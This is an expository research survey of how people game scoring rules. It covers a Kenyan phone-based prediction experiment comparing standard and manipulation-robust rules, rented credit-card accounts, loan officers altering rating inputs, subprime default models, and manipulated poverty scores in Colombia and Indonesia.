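The final stage ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Participants could now earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Four of the eight characteristics (income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill) came from the survey and tests at enrolment. The other four described people's contacts and phone use, such as how many texts they had sent in their first week. The researchers had recorded all eight before offering any rewards for them, so a participant who made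 more calls to look rich was gaming the rule, because the calls could not raise the recorded income.

The experiment randomized which characteristic a participant faced, which of the two rules set the payment, and how much the app revealed. The app always showed the characteristic and the maximum reward, and if the rule was transparent, it also showed the payment formula in plain words, with sliders for calculating what different amounts of calling or texting would earn. No participant faced an opaque rule for a characteristic after seeing a formula for it.

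To score the rules, the researchers worked out what each person should have received. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, explain that people in the top tenth of incomes deserved the full $10 and others proportionately less. For a yes-or-no characteristic, such as scoring above the median on the intelligence test, the right payment was either $10 or nothing. A rule's error is the typical gap between this amount and what the rule paid. (It is the root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight.)

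### How random rewards reveal manipulation costs

The app assigned reward rates at random, so people with a high rate were on average like people with a low rate or none. Any systematic difference in their behaviour was therefore caused by the reward.

Turning that difference into a cost requires a model. Björkegren and colleagues assume that each person has a natural level of each behaviour, x₀, and that moving to another level x costs them ½c(x − x₀)². The number c is the manipulation cost of that behaviour. Under this formula the first few extra texts are cheap and each further one is more of a burden. Someone who earns b cents per text keeps going until the next text costs as much as it pays, which happens when

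x − x₀ = b/c

The researchers can estimate c by dividing the reward by the change in behaviour it produces. If a reward of 1 cent per text leads people to send about 29 more texts a week than in control weeks, c is 1/29, or about 0.035. In practice, they estimated c for several dozen behaviours together, using all the reward rates and allowing for each person's usual habits and week-to-week fluctuations.

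| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The pattern is plausible because texts were cheap to send in Kenya, calls were relatively expensive, and receiving a call requires someone else's help. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

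Some of the individual estimates are rough, however. In a simple comparison, paying 1 cent per text produced 24.5 extra texts with a standard error of 16, which is compatible with anything from no effect to more than 50 texts. The evidence that people responded at all is much stronger, because the researchers could reject the hypothesis that none of the rewards affected the behaviour it targeted (p < 0.001). A few of the estimated costs run into the billions, presumably only because the researchers detected no response and their method pushes a cost upwards when the data contain little information about it.

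Björkegren and colleagues also tested the formula itself. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as the formula implies, although people seemed to respond less to deductions. The model simplifies by treating each behaviour separately. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most such side effects were too uncertain to estimate, so the researchers set them all to zero.

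People differed in how easily they could change their habits. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others, but observable traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of ease found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### How the costs change the rule

Both rules in the experiment calculate the payment as a fixed amount plus each feature multiplied by a weight. They use at most three features so that participants could read the formula on a small screen. The researchers fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a common method that seeks weights that minimize squared error on past data and drops features that add little. Fitting the rule this way assumes that people will keep using their phones as they did in the control weeks.

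To fit the robust rule, a computer considers many possible sets of weights. For each set, it

1. predicts how every person in the training data would behave if the app used those weights, by adding γb/c to their natural level of each behaviour, where b is now the weight and γ (gamma) is the person's skill at gaming, equal to about 1 for a typical participant;
2. calculates what the rule would pay them for this changed behaviour;
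3. compares the payment with what they should have received.

It then chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error plus the same penalty that LASSO uses to keep weights small. In the terms of strategic classification, the institution moves first and anticipates how people will respond.

The formula shows why some features lose weight. If a feature has weight b, people change it by γb/c and each unit of change is worth b to them, so gaming adds γb²/c to the payment. If γ were the same for everybody, gaming would add the same amount to every payment and the rule could subtract it, as the institution in the earlier example did by raising its cut-off by 0.2. But γ varies between people and is unobserved, so payments depend partly on how good people are at gaming. This distortion is largest for features with large weights and low costs.

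For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With a cost of 0.035, gaming the deduction for texts adds 4.5γ cents to the payment. The robust rule cut the deduction to about a quarter of its size, 0.107 cents, which reduces the amount added by more than nine tenths, to 0.33γ cents. It also replaced the number of texts received with the number of texts in the evening, which is somewhat harder to change. It kept most of the weight on calls.

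The fitting also requires an estimate of how widely γ varies, and the researchers had less evidence for this. They controlled the variation with a single setting. Before they had any results from the final stage, they used simulations to choose a value large enough to make the robust rules noticeably different from the standard ones.

### What the tests predicted and what happened

The table shows the average error over all eight characteristics, in dollars.

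| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test on control-week data | 3.660 | 3.737 |
| Model's forecast for a transparent rule | 7.777 | 4.018 |
| Actual error, opaque rule | 3.780 | 3.710 |
| Actual error, transparent rule | 4.641 | 4.130 |

The first row shows the evidence a developer would normally have before launch, and it favours the standard rule by 8 cents. Once participants could see the formula, the robust rule did better by 51 cents, or 11% (p = 0.021). A developer relying on the control data would therefore have chosen the wrong rule for transparent use. The 8-cent difference was statistically significant, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the wrong choice.

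With an opaque rule, the errors stayed close to those in the control-week test. The robust rule did 7 cents better, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.089). Participants who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong. The standard income rule deducted money for sending texts, but people who couldn't see the formula sent about 12 more than in control weeks, while those who saw it sent about 17 fewer. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the pattern was similar for the other characteristics. Of the estimated changes in behaviour, 61% went against the direction the rule rewarded when it was opaque, while 75% went in that direction when it was transparent.

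The model of manipulation costs correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better than the standard one under transparency, but it greatly overestimated the damage to the standard rule. It predicted that the standard rule's error would rise by $4.12 from its level in the control data, but the actual rise was $0.98. For the robust rule, the prediction of 4.018 was close to the actual 4.130. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and does not need to predict the amount of gaming exactly. If so, developers could manage with rough estimates of manipulation costs.

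The income rule suggests one possible reason for the exaggeration. A participant with a γ of 1 would gain only about 5 cents by gaming it, which could hardly affect an error of more than $3.50, yet the model forecast that the error would rise by 13 cents. Most of that increase must come from people with far more than typical skill, and there may have been fewer of them in reality than in the model.

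The forecasts also depend heavily on the details of the estimation. The 2026 appendix slightly revises the figures for the standard and robust rules, to 3.659 and 3.732 on control data and to 7.805 and 4.025 for the forecast, and leaves the actual errors unchanged. It also reports a forecast of 5.830 for the standard rule and 3.812 for the robust one, based on the preliminary cost estimates that the researchers had during the experiment. After the experiment they found that their software had stopped at a poor solution. Correcting this moved the forecast for the standard rule about $2 further from the actual result. Both versions rank the two rules correctly, so the ranking deserves more trust than the size of the difference.

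Björkegren and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts ranked all the rules they had used, for every characteristic, in the right order. For opaque rules, the most accurate forecast assumed that people would behave as they did in the control weeks. The ranking from that forecast had a correlation of less than 0.5 with the actual ranking when the rules were transparent. The model of manipulation costs did much better for transparent rules, and was almost as accurate as the control-week forecast had been for opaque ones.

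This success depended on the setting for how widely γ varies. With no variation, the model ordered the transparent rules no better than control behaviour did, and with too much it did worse. After a few weeks, the researchers could compare different values with real responses, and they kept their original one, though they tried another in one later week. A developer who has not yet launched would have no such responses to check against.

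### Reasons to expect a smaller advantage elsewhere

The choice of characteristics probably increased the robust rule's advantage. The researchers preferred characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select cases sensitive to gaming. Several of the eight characteristics were themselves measures of phone use. A rule that predicts how many texts someone usually sends will rely on counts of texts, which are among the easiest features to change. The average advantage of 51 cents is therefore not a good estimate of the advantage for a characteristic chosen at random.

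The evidence is weaker for income, which is closer to what a lender or an aid programme would want to know. The robust rule's error under transparency was 3.484, against 3.675 for the standard rule. This difference of 19 cents comes from only 164 weekly observations and could well be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, which the researchers attribute to observing a small and fairly uniform group of people for a short time. For intelligence, the standard rule's error on control data was $4.97, and a rule that ignored phone use and paid everyone $5 would have had an error of about $5. When features predict this poorly, a developer can reduce their weights with almost no loss of accuracy. A lender whose features predict repayment well would lose more accuracy by giving them up.

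Some of the people who tested the final rules had earlier helped to measure how hard the behaviours were to change, so they may have had practice at changing them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without anyone who had been rewarded for a behaviour in the rule they later faced. The results when participants could see the rule hardly changed, with errors of 4.682 for the standard rule and 4.113 for the robust one. The effect of dropout is harder to assess. By the last active week of December, 984 people were still taking part, and the analysis covers only weeks in which a participant accepted the challenge and uploaded data. Those who stayed may have been keener on the rewards than the average phone owner.

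### Retraining, leaving out features and asking experts

An operator without measured costs could launch the standard rule and retrain it as people respond. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this for income and intelligence, using the costs from the experiment. Retraining improved performance for about four rounds, bringing it close to that of the robust rule, but performance then declined. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained. Stopping after four rounds would have worked well, but the operator would have had no obvious signal to do so.

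The usual checks would miss the problem in an artificial example from the same paper, which the researchers designed to make gaming very harmful. The standard rule has an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 after people respond. Retraining on the data from those responses produces a rule with an error of 1.9 on that data and 1,491 once people respond to the new rule. Further retraining switches back and forth between similar rules and never reaches a performatively stable one. The operator can prevent this switching by keeping the data from every earlier round and fitting the rule to all of it. The error then settles at 7.19, close to the robust rule's 6.86, though the errors after the first two launches are still very large.

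Another option is to leave out the features that people can change most easily. The 2026 appendix tests this by restricting the standard method to the half of the features that are hardest to change. For income, the more practical of the two cases, this crude exclusion lowers the model's forecast of the error under transparency from 3.876 to 3.602, almost as low as the robust rule's 3.591. (These versions of the rules differ slightly from the ones in the experiment.) For intelligence, the forecast rises slightly, from 4.988 to 4.991, because the restriction removes useful information, while the robust rule reaches 4.975. The operator still needs to know which features are easy to change, and the simulation took that information from the experiment.

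The researchers also tried a survey as a cheaper way to learn the same thing. They asked 171 people, 13 of them experts in relevant fields and the rest online workers, to predict how much a typical Kenyan phone owner would change various behaviours for a given reward. For example, respondents predicted how many texts someone who usually sends 55 a week would send if paid 2 cents for each. Online workers earned a bonus for each prediction close to the experimental result.

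The costs implied by these answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents underestimated how much costs differed between behaviours. In the experiment, making a call was about 14 times as costly as sending a text, but the survey answers implied a ratio of only 1.4. One online worker did spot a trick that designers might overlook, which was to call a friend and leave the line open all day if the reward per second of talk exceeded the price of a call.

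Even these poor estimates may be useful. A robust rule for income fitted with the survey's cost estimates had a forecast error of 3.644 under transparency, achieving about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave. For intelligence, the survey's estimates made no real difference. All these comparisons rely on the model that overestimated the standard rule's error in the experiment, so the true benefits of retraining, exclusion and survey estimates could be considerably smaller.

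### The cost of transparency

Publishing a rule makes it easier to game. In the experiment, revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from 3.780 to 4.641. If the operator switched to the robust rule at the same time, the error rose only to 4.130, which is 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. The robust method thus removed 59% of the increase in error caused by transparency. The model of manipulation costs gives an increase of 9.8% for the robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues calculated this after the experiment, using their final cost estimates, but they point out that the calculation needs only information that the first stage can provide. An operator could therefore estimate how much error publishing a robust rule would add before putting it into use. The result depends on the cost estimates, and the preliminary ones imply an increase of only about 4%. For the standard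 rule, the final estimates give an increase of 112%, nearly five times the actual figure.

These percentages are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 percentage points for the 23% and 4.2 for the 9.3%. Earlier drafts about the same experiment gave different values. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17% and 6%. In each version, the robust rule removed more than half of the loss.

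How far this applies to real lending depends partly on the rewards. Participants facing transparent rules earned an average of $3.50 to $4 a week, not far below the typical phone-based loan in Kenya at the time, which was $4.80. Unlike borrowers, they could keep the money, so the incentive was realistic or even strong for loans of this size. It was tiny compared with a mortgage or a job, for which people might put in far more effort or pay somebody to help them.

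The experiment's short duration matters more for the comparison between secret and published rules. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the researchers deliberately limited what participants could learn from one challenge to the next. The secret rules performed well under these conditions. If people had gradually worked out the formula, the secret rule would have become less accurate too, and publishing it would have made less difference to accuracy. Borrowers who apply repeatedly, and can exchange advice with others who have been accepted or refused, have years to learn what a lender rewards.

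## Credit scores and the people who learn to work around them

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay, using credit bureaus' records of their borrowing. American lenders have used credit scores for decades, so people have had much longer to adapt to them than to the phone-based scoring in the Nairobi experiment. Borrowers can change what their records contain, and bank staff can change the details they enter for an applicant. A lender that sells its loans can also stop asking about anything the score leaves out. Borrowers with the same score are then riskier than before, even though every record is accurate.

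### Renting a stranger's card account

An American cardholder can name another person as an authorised user, who may spend on the account but does not owe the debt. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due?* how this became a way to buy a better score. In the 1970s, women complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only under their husbands' names. Federal rules therefore require lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider it when that spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally report all authorised users without noting which ones are spouses, so makers of scores could not tell spouses from other users, and traditionally gave all these accounts the same weight as a person's own.

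When a cardholder adds an authorized user to an account, the account's whole history appears on that user's credit record. Someone who joins a 15-year-old account today can gain 15 years of punctual payments. In 2007, companies began to sell access to such accounts. The customer paid a fee, and the company passed part of it to a cardholder with a good record. The customer received neither a card nor the account number. This is gaming because it improves the customer's credit record without changing their income, debts or habits.

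Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how much a customer could gain. They used a national sample of credit records from June 2003, of which 232,467 contained enough information to score. Their model imitated commercial ones and gave scores as percentiles from 0 to 100. They then added to every record an imaginary 16-year-old account with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

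The average score rose by 6.9 points. For people with no more than two accounts of their own, it rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, those with the weakest scores, moved into near-prime. The gain was much smaller for people with recent missed payments. Among subprime borrowers who had missed at least two payments in the past two years, only 7.9% moved into near-prime. All these figures are upper bounds, since few accounts available to rent would be as good as the imaginary one.

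In the same sample, 35% of people had at least one authorised-user account, but this figure does not show how many people were gaming their scores. The records predate the rental companies, and most of these accounts presumably belonged to relatives. The accounts raised their users' scores by only half a point on average. Avery and colleagues did not try to count people who rented accounts, and thought it difficult or impossible to identify them from bureau records. The study therefore shows how much a rented account could raise a score, but not how many people rented one or how many of them later defaulted.

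The sellers promised more than most customers could expect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against BoostMyScore, a Denver company that charged between $325 and $4,000 or more and advertised that many customers gained about 120 points in as little as two weeks. According to the FTC, the company could not support its claims, and it advised cardholders to hang up if bank staff asked too many questions. The settlement bars it from marketing services that add people to accounts they cannot actually use. In an earlier case against another seller, a scientist from FICO, which makes the most familiar American credit score, testified for the FTC. Duque-Ribeiro's *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* reports that FICO's simulations showed an added account rarely lifted a low score into the 700s within a short time. FICO had an interest in showing that its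 score was robust, but the Federal Reserve's results are consistent with the simulations, since they show that a rented account helped people with short credit records much more than people with missed payments.

Credit-scoring companies responded in different ways. VantageScore, a competitor of FICO, leaves authorised-user accounts out. FICO kept them but reduced their weight, and Duque-Ribeiro, who managed its scores business, writes that the company designed its FICO 8 score to resist rented accounts. Leaving the accounts out can also lower the scores of people who never rented one. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, authorised users with thin records lost about five points on average. Some of them were probably young people whose parents had added them to a card to help them build a credit history.

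The problem still shapes the design of scores. FICO states in a November 2025 overview that a newer version, FICO Score 10T, distinguishes authorised users and puts less emphasis on their accounts, to reduce the risk from rentals. In the same document, FICO compares 10T with the older versions that mortgage lenders most commonly use. Lenders benefit from a better defence in a new version only after they adopt it.

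### Paying down debt before applying

Borrowers can also raise their scores by reducing what they owe. In the Federal Reserve sample, people who used less than a quarter of their card limits had an average score of 72.4, while those who used three quarters or more averaged 26.6. Someone who pays off a card for good has lower monthly payments and more money left for the next loan, which is improvement if it makes repayment more likely. Someone who borrows from a relative to clear the card for a month and runs the balance up again after approval has gamed the score, but may have the same balance as the first borrower on the day of the application.

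A longer record helps distinguish a brief repayment from a habit of keeping balances low. FICO Score 10T uses 24 months of debt history, so a brief repayment should count for less than it would in a score based only on the latest balance. FICO presents this as a way to improve predictions and does not mention gaming. Even a long record does not prove that paying down debt makes people more reliable, because people who are already careful may be more likely to keep their balances low.

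The new version also ignores debts that went to a collection agency if the borrower has since paid them. Paying such a debt costs money and reduces what the borrower owes, but it doesn't erase the earlier failure to pay. The new version also counts rent accounts if someone reports them to a bureau. If the landlord reports them, a tenant can build this record only by paying the rent, whereas a rented card account requires no debt payments.

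### Loan officers who changed the inputs

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that approved consumer loans using an internal rating from 1 (best) to 24. The rating combined an external credit score with the applicant's personal details, account history, income, expenses, assets and debts. The system rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off, and the loan officer could not override the rejection. But the officer could change the inputs and request a new rating.

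Officers had good reasons to do this. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether the borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them at least once a week. In January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the European economy, but it left the officers' targets unchanged.

In May 2009, for example, a customer applied for €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the rating came out at 12, one step short of passing. The officer changed the debts to €10,000 and the income to €1,950, and the rating came out at 11. The officer next tried debts of €19,000, which failed, then went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

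The researchers could see this because one little-used system archived every attempt, which officers generally did not know. It recorded 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. Before the bank moved the cut-off from 14 to 11, applications first rated 14, which just passed, averaged 2.09 attempts, while those first rated 15, which just failed, averaged 3.23. After the change, the jump appeared at the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 attempts at 11 and 2.76 at 12. The bank changed nothing else about the ratings or the bonuses, so this is strong evidence that officers were responding to the cut-off.

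Repeated attempts might still be honest, since an officer whose customer narrowly fails has reason to look for typing errors. If officers were only correcting errors, loans with many attempts should default no more often than others with the same final rating. Berg and colleagues tested this by comparing defaults in the first 12 months.

| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
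| All, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Rated 14 (the cut-off), before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated 11 (the cut-off), from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Among loans rated two steps better than the cut-off, where officers had much less to gain, the difference almost disappeared. The first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not. Defaults were more common when officers made their changes quickly and when they lowered debts or expenses. An officer needs documents to add income, but can reduce debts just by leaving some out. Some of the extra attempts were presumably honest corrections, so the table presumably understates how risky the manipulated loans were.

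*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that manipulation was widespread and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

An experiment at another company supports the idea that pay was a cause. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied loan officers who moved from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. They had some say in approvals, so the increase may reflect lenient judgement as well as altered information.

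The European case also shows why it is difficult to measure how hard a rating is to manipulate. An experiment like the one in Kenya, run on this bank's customers, would have missed the easiest way to change the rating, which was for an officer to enter a smaller number.

### Lenders who stopped looking beyond the score

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig argue that lenders' behaviour undermined the models used for American subprime mortgages. A loan officer can learn things that no score includes, such as that an applicant may soon lose their job or that an appraiser has inflated the house's value. This takes time, but it is worthwhile if the lender keeps the loan and bears the loss from a default.

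After 2000, lenders sold many more subprime mortgages to investors in bundles, a practice called securitisation. Investors could not verify a loan officer's impressions of applicants, so they paid according to recorded information, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender that rejected a doubtful applicant with an acceptable score therefore lost a sale and got no higher price for its other loans.

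Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and 20 of them would default. A lender that makes enquiries and turns away 15 of those 20 has 5 defaults among 85 loans, or about 6%. A lender that accepts everyone has a default rate of 20%. An analyst who fits a model to the first lender's loans will predict 6% for the second lender too. That prediction is wrong even though no applicant has lied or changed and the score is calculated as before.

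Rajan and colleagues could not observe the unrecorded information, so they looked for signs that lenders had stopped using it. In their data, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Interest rates also became more similar among borrowers with the same score, especially a low one. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), concludes that lenders came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors.

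The researchers then fitted a standard default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model predicted only about 6.1%. The table shows by how many percentage points the 2009 draft's models underpredicted defaults. For the last two columns, the researchers refitted the models for each year using all earlier loans.

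| Year of loan | Fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted yearly | Refitted yearly, with later house prices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices are another possible explanation, because borrowers who owe more than their house is worth cannot clear the debt by selling it. The last column shows the model's error when it is also given the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan. This removes about two fifths of the error for loans made in 2005 and three fifths for 2006, but makes little difference for loans made between 2001 and 2004. National house prices did not fall in the two years after those earlier loans, yet the model already underpredicted their defaults.

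The test favours the house-price explanation because it gives the model information that no forecaster could have had. However, the model learned the effect of house prices mostly from years when prices were rising. If falling prices do more damage than those years suggest, some of the remaining error is also due to house prices.

The pattern of errors is further evidence. The model did worst for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, the people an officer's enquiries would have revealed most about. From 2003, it also did worse on loans with little documentation of the borrower's income and assets than on fully documented ones. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same areas, so local economic differences are unlikely to explain the gap, unless borrowers with little documentation were more sensitive to a downturn.

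Rajan and colleagues also checked whether borrowers had inflated their scores. Inflated scores should have dropped soon after the loan. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, for whom the model worked better, and equally common among borrowers with and without full documentation. Gaming by borrowers therefore does not explain the pattern, although this check would miss inflation that lasted more than a year.

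Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, give stronger grounds for doubt. They fitted models to mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. A model fitted on 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37% for house purchases and 52% for refinancing. When they gave it the actual later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment, the shortfall shrank to 12% and 32%, so changes in the economy explain much of the failure.

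Models also kept failing after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues had studied almost disappeared. A model fitted on 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42% for purchases and 52% for refinancing, even when it was given the actual economic conditions. A more flexible machine-learning method usually did worse. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how the information recorded when a loan is made relates to the events that later trigger default, which is mostly ordinary drift in the terms used here.

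Their results show that default models can fail without a boom in private securitisation, but the boom may still have had an effect while it lasted. Their data begin in 2004, after much of the change that Rajan and colleagues describe, and lenders still sold most mortgages after the crisis, mainly through government-backed channels. Lenders' behaviour probably explains some of the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were rising, and a smaller share of the errors after that. Neither study separates the effect of lenders' behaviour from that of the economy precisely enough to give a figure.

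### What a back-test would have shown

A back-test applies a rule to past cases whose outcomes the developer already knows. Avery and colleagues used Federal Reserve records to run a test of authorised-user accounts close to the one a developer would have run before the rental companies appeared. They used scores from June 2003 to predict how people would handle accounts they opened in the following six months. At each score, they compared the share of bad payers who fell below it with the share of good payers who did, and they used the largest gap as their measure of accuracy. The gap was 57.1 percentage points when the scores included authorised-user accounts and 57.0 when they didn't. Including the accounts generally improved accuracy more for people with few accounts or short histories. A back-test would therefore have supported keeping the accounts in the score, especially for these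 people, whose scores a rented account could raise most.

At the European bank, a back-test of the tighter cut-off would have taken the loans from 2008, removed those rated 12 to 14 and counted the defaults among the rest. Loans rated 11 were then three steps better than the cut-off, so officers had little reason to alter their inputs. The test would have treated applicants rated 12 as gone for good, but after the change some of them came back rated 11. A later test on the loans from 2009 would have included their defaults without showing what caused them. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so the €4,000 loan would have appeared as an ordinary loan to somebody with debts of €10,000. An analyst might have refitted the model to the false figures. The evidence of altered inputs was in the archive of earlier attempts, which the bank's risk managers had rarely used.

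The subprime model would have passed this check. Rajan and colleagues used models fitted on earlier years to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, and the average error was close to zero. The later failure would have taken time to appear, because the researchers counted defaults over two years. Even the models refitted each year in the table use information that lenders did not yet have. Fitting a model on all loans through 2004 requires repayment records through the end of 2006, so nobody could have used that model to decide on loans in 2005.

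## Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Unlike lenders, who eventually find out who repaid, governments that pay benefits to the poor may never find out what recipients earn, because in many countries most people work informally and leave no tax records. Many of these governments use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's standard of living from traits an interviewer can record, such as the roof material, the number of children or whether it has a refrigerator. Households below a cut-off qualify for benefits.

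*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023), a preliminary draft, describes how poverty scores are usually produced. Statisticians survey 5,000 to 20,000 households in detail, including how much each one spends, and fit a model that predicts spending from 10 to 50 traits. Interviewers then collect only those traits from every household that might qualify. More than fifty low- and middle-income countries use tests of this kind. Even with a new formula, a test meant to find the poorest 30% of households missed about 37% of them in data from six countries.

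### The cluster of scores at 47

Colombia began its Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, in 1994. A formula gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its utilities, housing, education and demographic details. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the scores, but municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

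Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. At first, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, scores began to cluster at and just below 47, with a sharp drop immediately above. On the study's scale, the estimated drop was between 0.02 and 0.08 in each year from 1994 to 1997, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, rose to 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003.

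A jump like this is suspicious because poverty varies gradually across families, so a score of 47 should be about as common as a score of 48. Suppose 1,000 families would get each score if nobody altered the results. If somebody lowers the scores of 300 families from 48 to 47, there will be 1,300 families at 47 and 700 at 48. An analyst can see this gap without knowing any family's true circumstances.

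Camacho and Conover found evidence against several innocent explanations for the jump at 47. To check whether the formula itself produced more low scores, they counted its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47. Scores calculated from a separate household survey in 2003 showed no jump either, which suggests that Colombia's 1999 recession was not the cause. A later shift by municipalities towards poorer neighbourhoods is also an unlikely explanation, because the mix of neighbourhoods changed little and such a shift would move the whole distribution without creating a break at 47.

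The size of the jump does not measure the total amount of manipulation. If somebody lowers those 300 families' scores from 48 to 31, the jump at the cut-off is only half as large. If somebody lowers them from 80 to 31, there is no jump at 47. People also leave no cluster when they have no sharp cut-off to aim at, for example because benefits shrink gradually as scores rise or because nobody knows how answers translate into scores. If every family hides enough possessions to lower its score by three points, the whole distribution shifts down three points and stays smooth.

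To detect that kind of shift, an analyst needs measurements from people who had no reason to change their answers. In 1997, before the jump appeared, scores in the Colombian census were already lower than scores calculated from a separate survey. Families may have been hiding assets, or municipalities may have concentrated their interviews in poorer areas, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. By 2003, the difference was much larger. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys.

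The designers had tried out the census questions in a 1993 survey, when no benefits depended on the answers. A held-out test on that survey would have covered people with no reason to lie, and it would not have involved the municipal staff who later handled the data. Monitoring the first results would not have helped much either, because the 1994 scores closely resembled those from the survey.

### Who changed the scores

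The jump appeared shortly after officials received the formula, which suggests that they were responsible for it. Camacho and Conover also looked for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people in the places and months where such repetition was most common. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31. These people had the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person, but they lived in different neighbourhoods, so it is very unlikely that households produced the match by copying from their neighbours.

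The researchers then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the official scores and showed the same jump, so whoever was responsible had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate a lower score. A few municipalities recorded scores that the formula could not generate.

Politicians had a motive because benefits could win votes. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller where more people read newspapers or where there were more community organisations, which could monitor officials. These relationships are modest. Where the winner's lead was about 18 percentage points smaller, the jump was larger by less than a fifth of its usual variation between municipalities.

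Households probably contributed too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families hiding assets or borrowing children for the interview. The 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers are only about a seventh of the estimated three million, so the direct evidence against officials covers a minority of cases. But false answers from households alone would not explain why a break appeared exactly at 47 just after officials learned the formula. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the earlier timing of interviews strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt.

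### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Researchers in Colombia had to infer manipulation from old records, but Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, were able to run an experiment inside Indonesia's benefit system. Indonesia sends interviewers to households that might be poor every three or four years. The 2015 round covered 25 million households with 92 million people. Officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would help decide who received benefits, but they kept the formula secret.

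The researchers had the government add two questions, which varied at random between the country's 34 provinces. One asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and the other about either active mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government did not use the answers to choose recipients, but households could not have known that. Most questions also reappear in later rounds, so a family had some reason to avoid buying a television before the next census.

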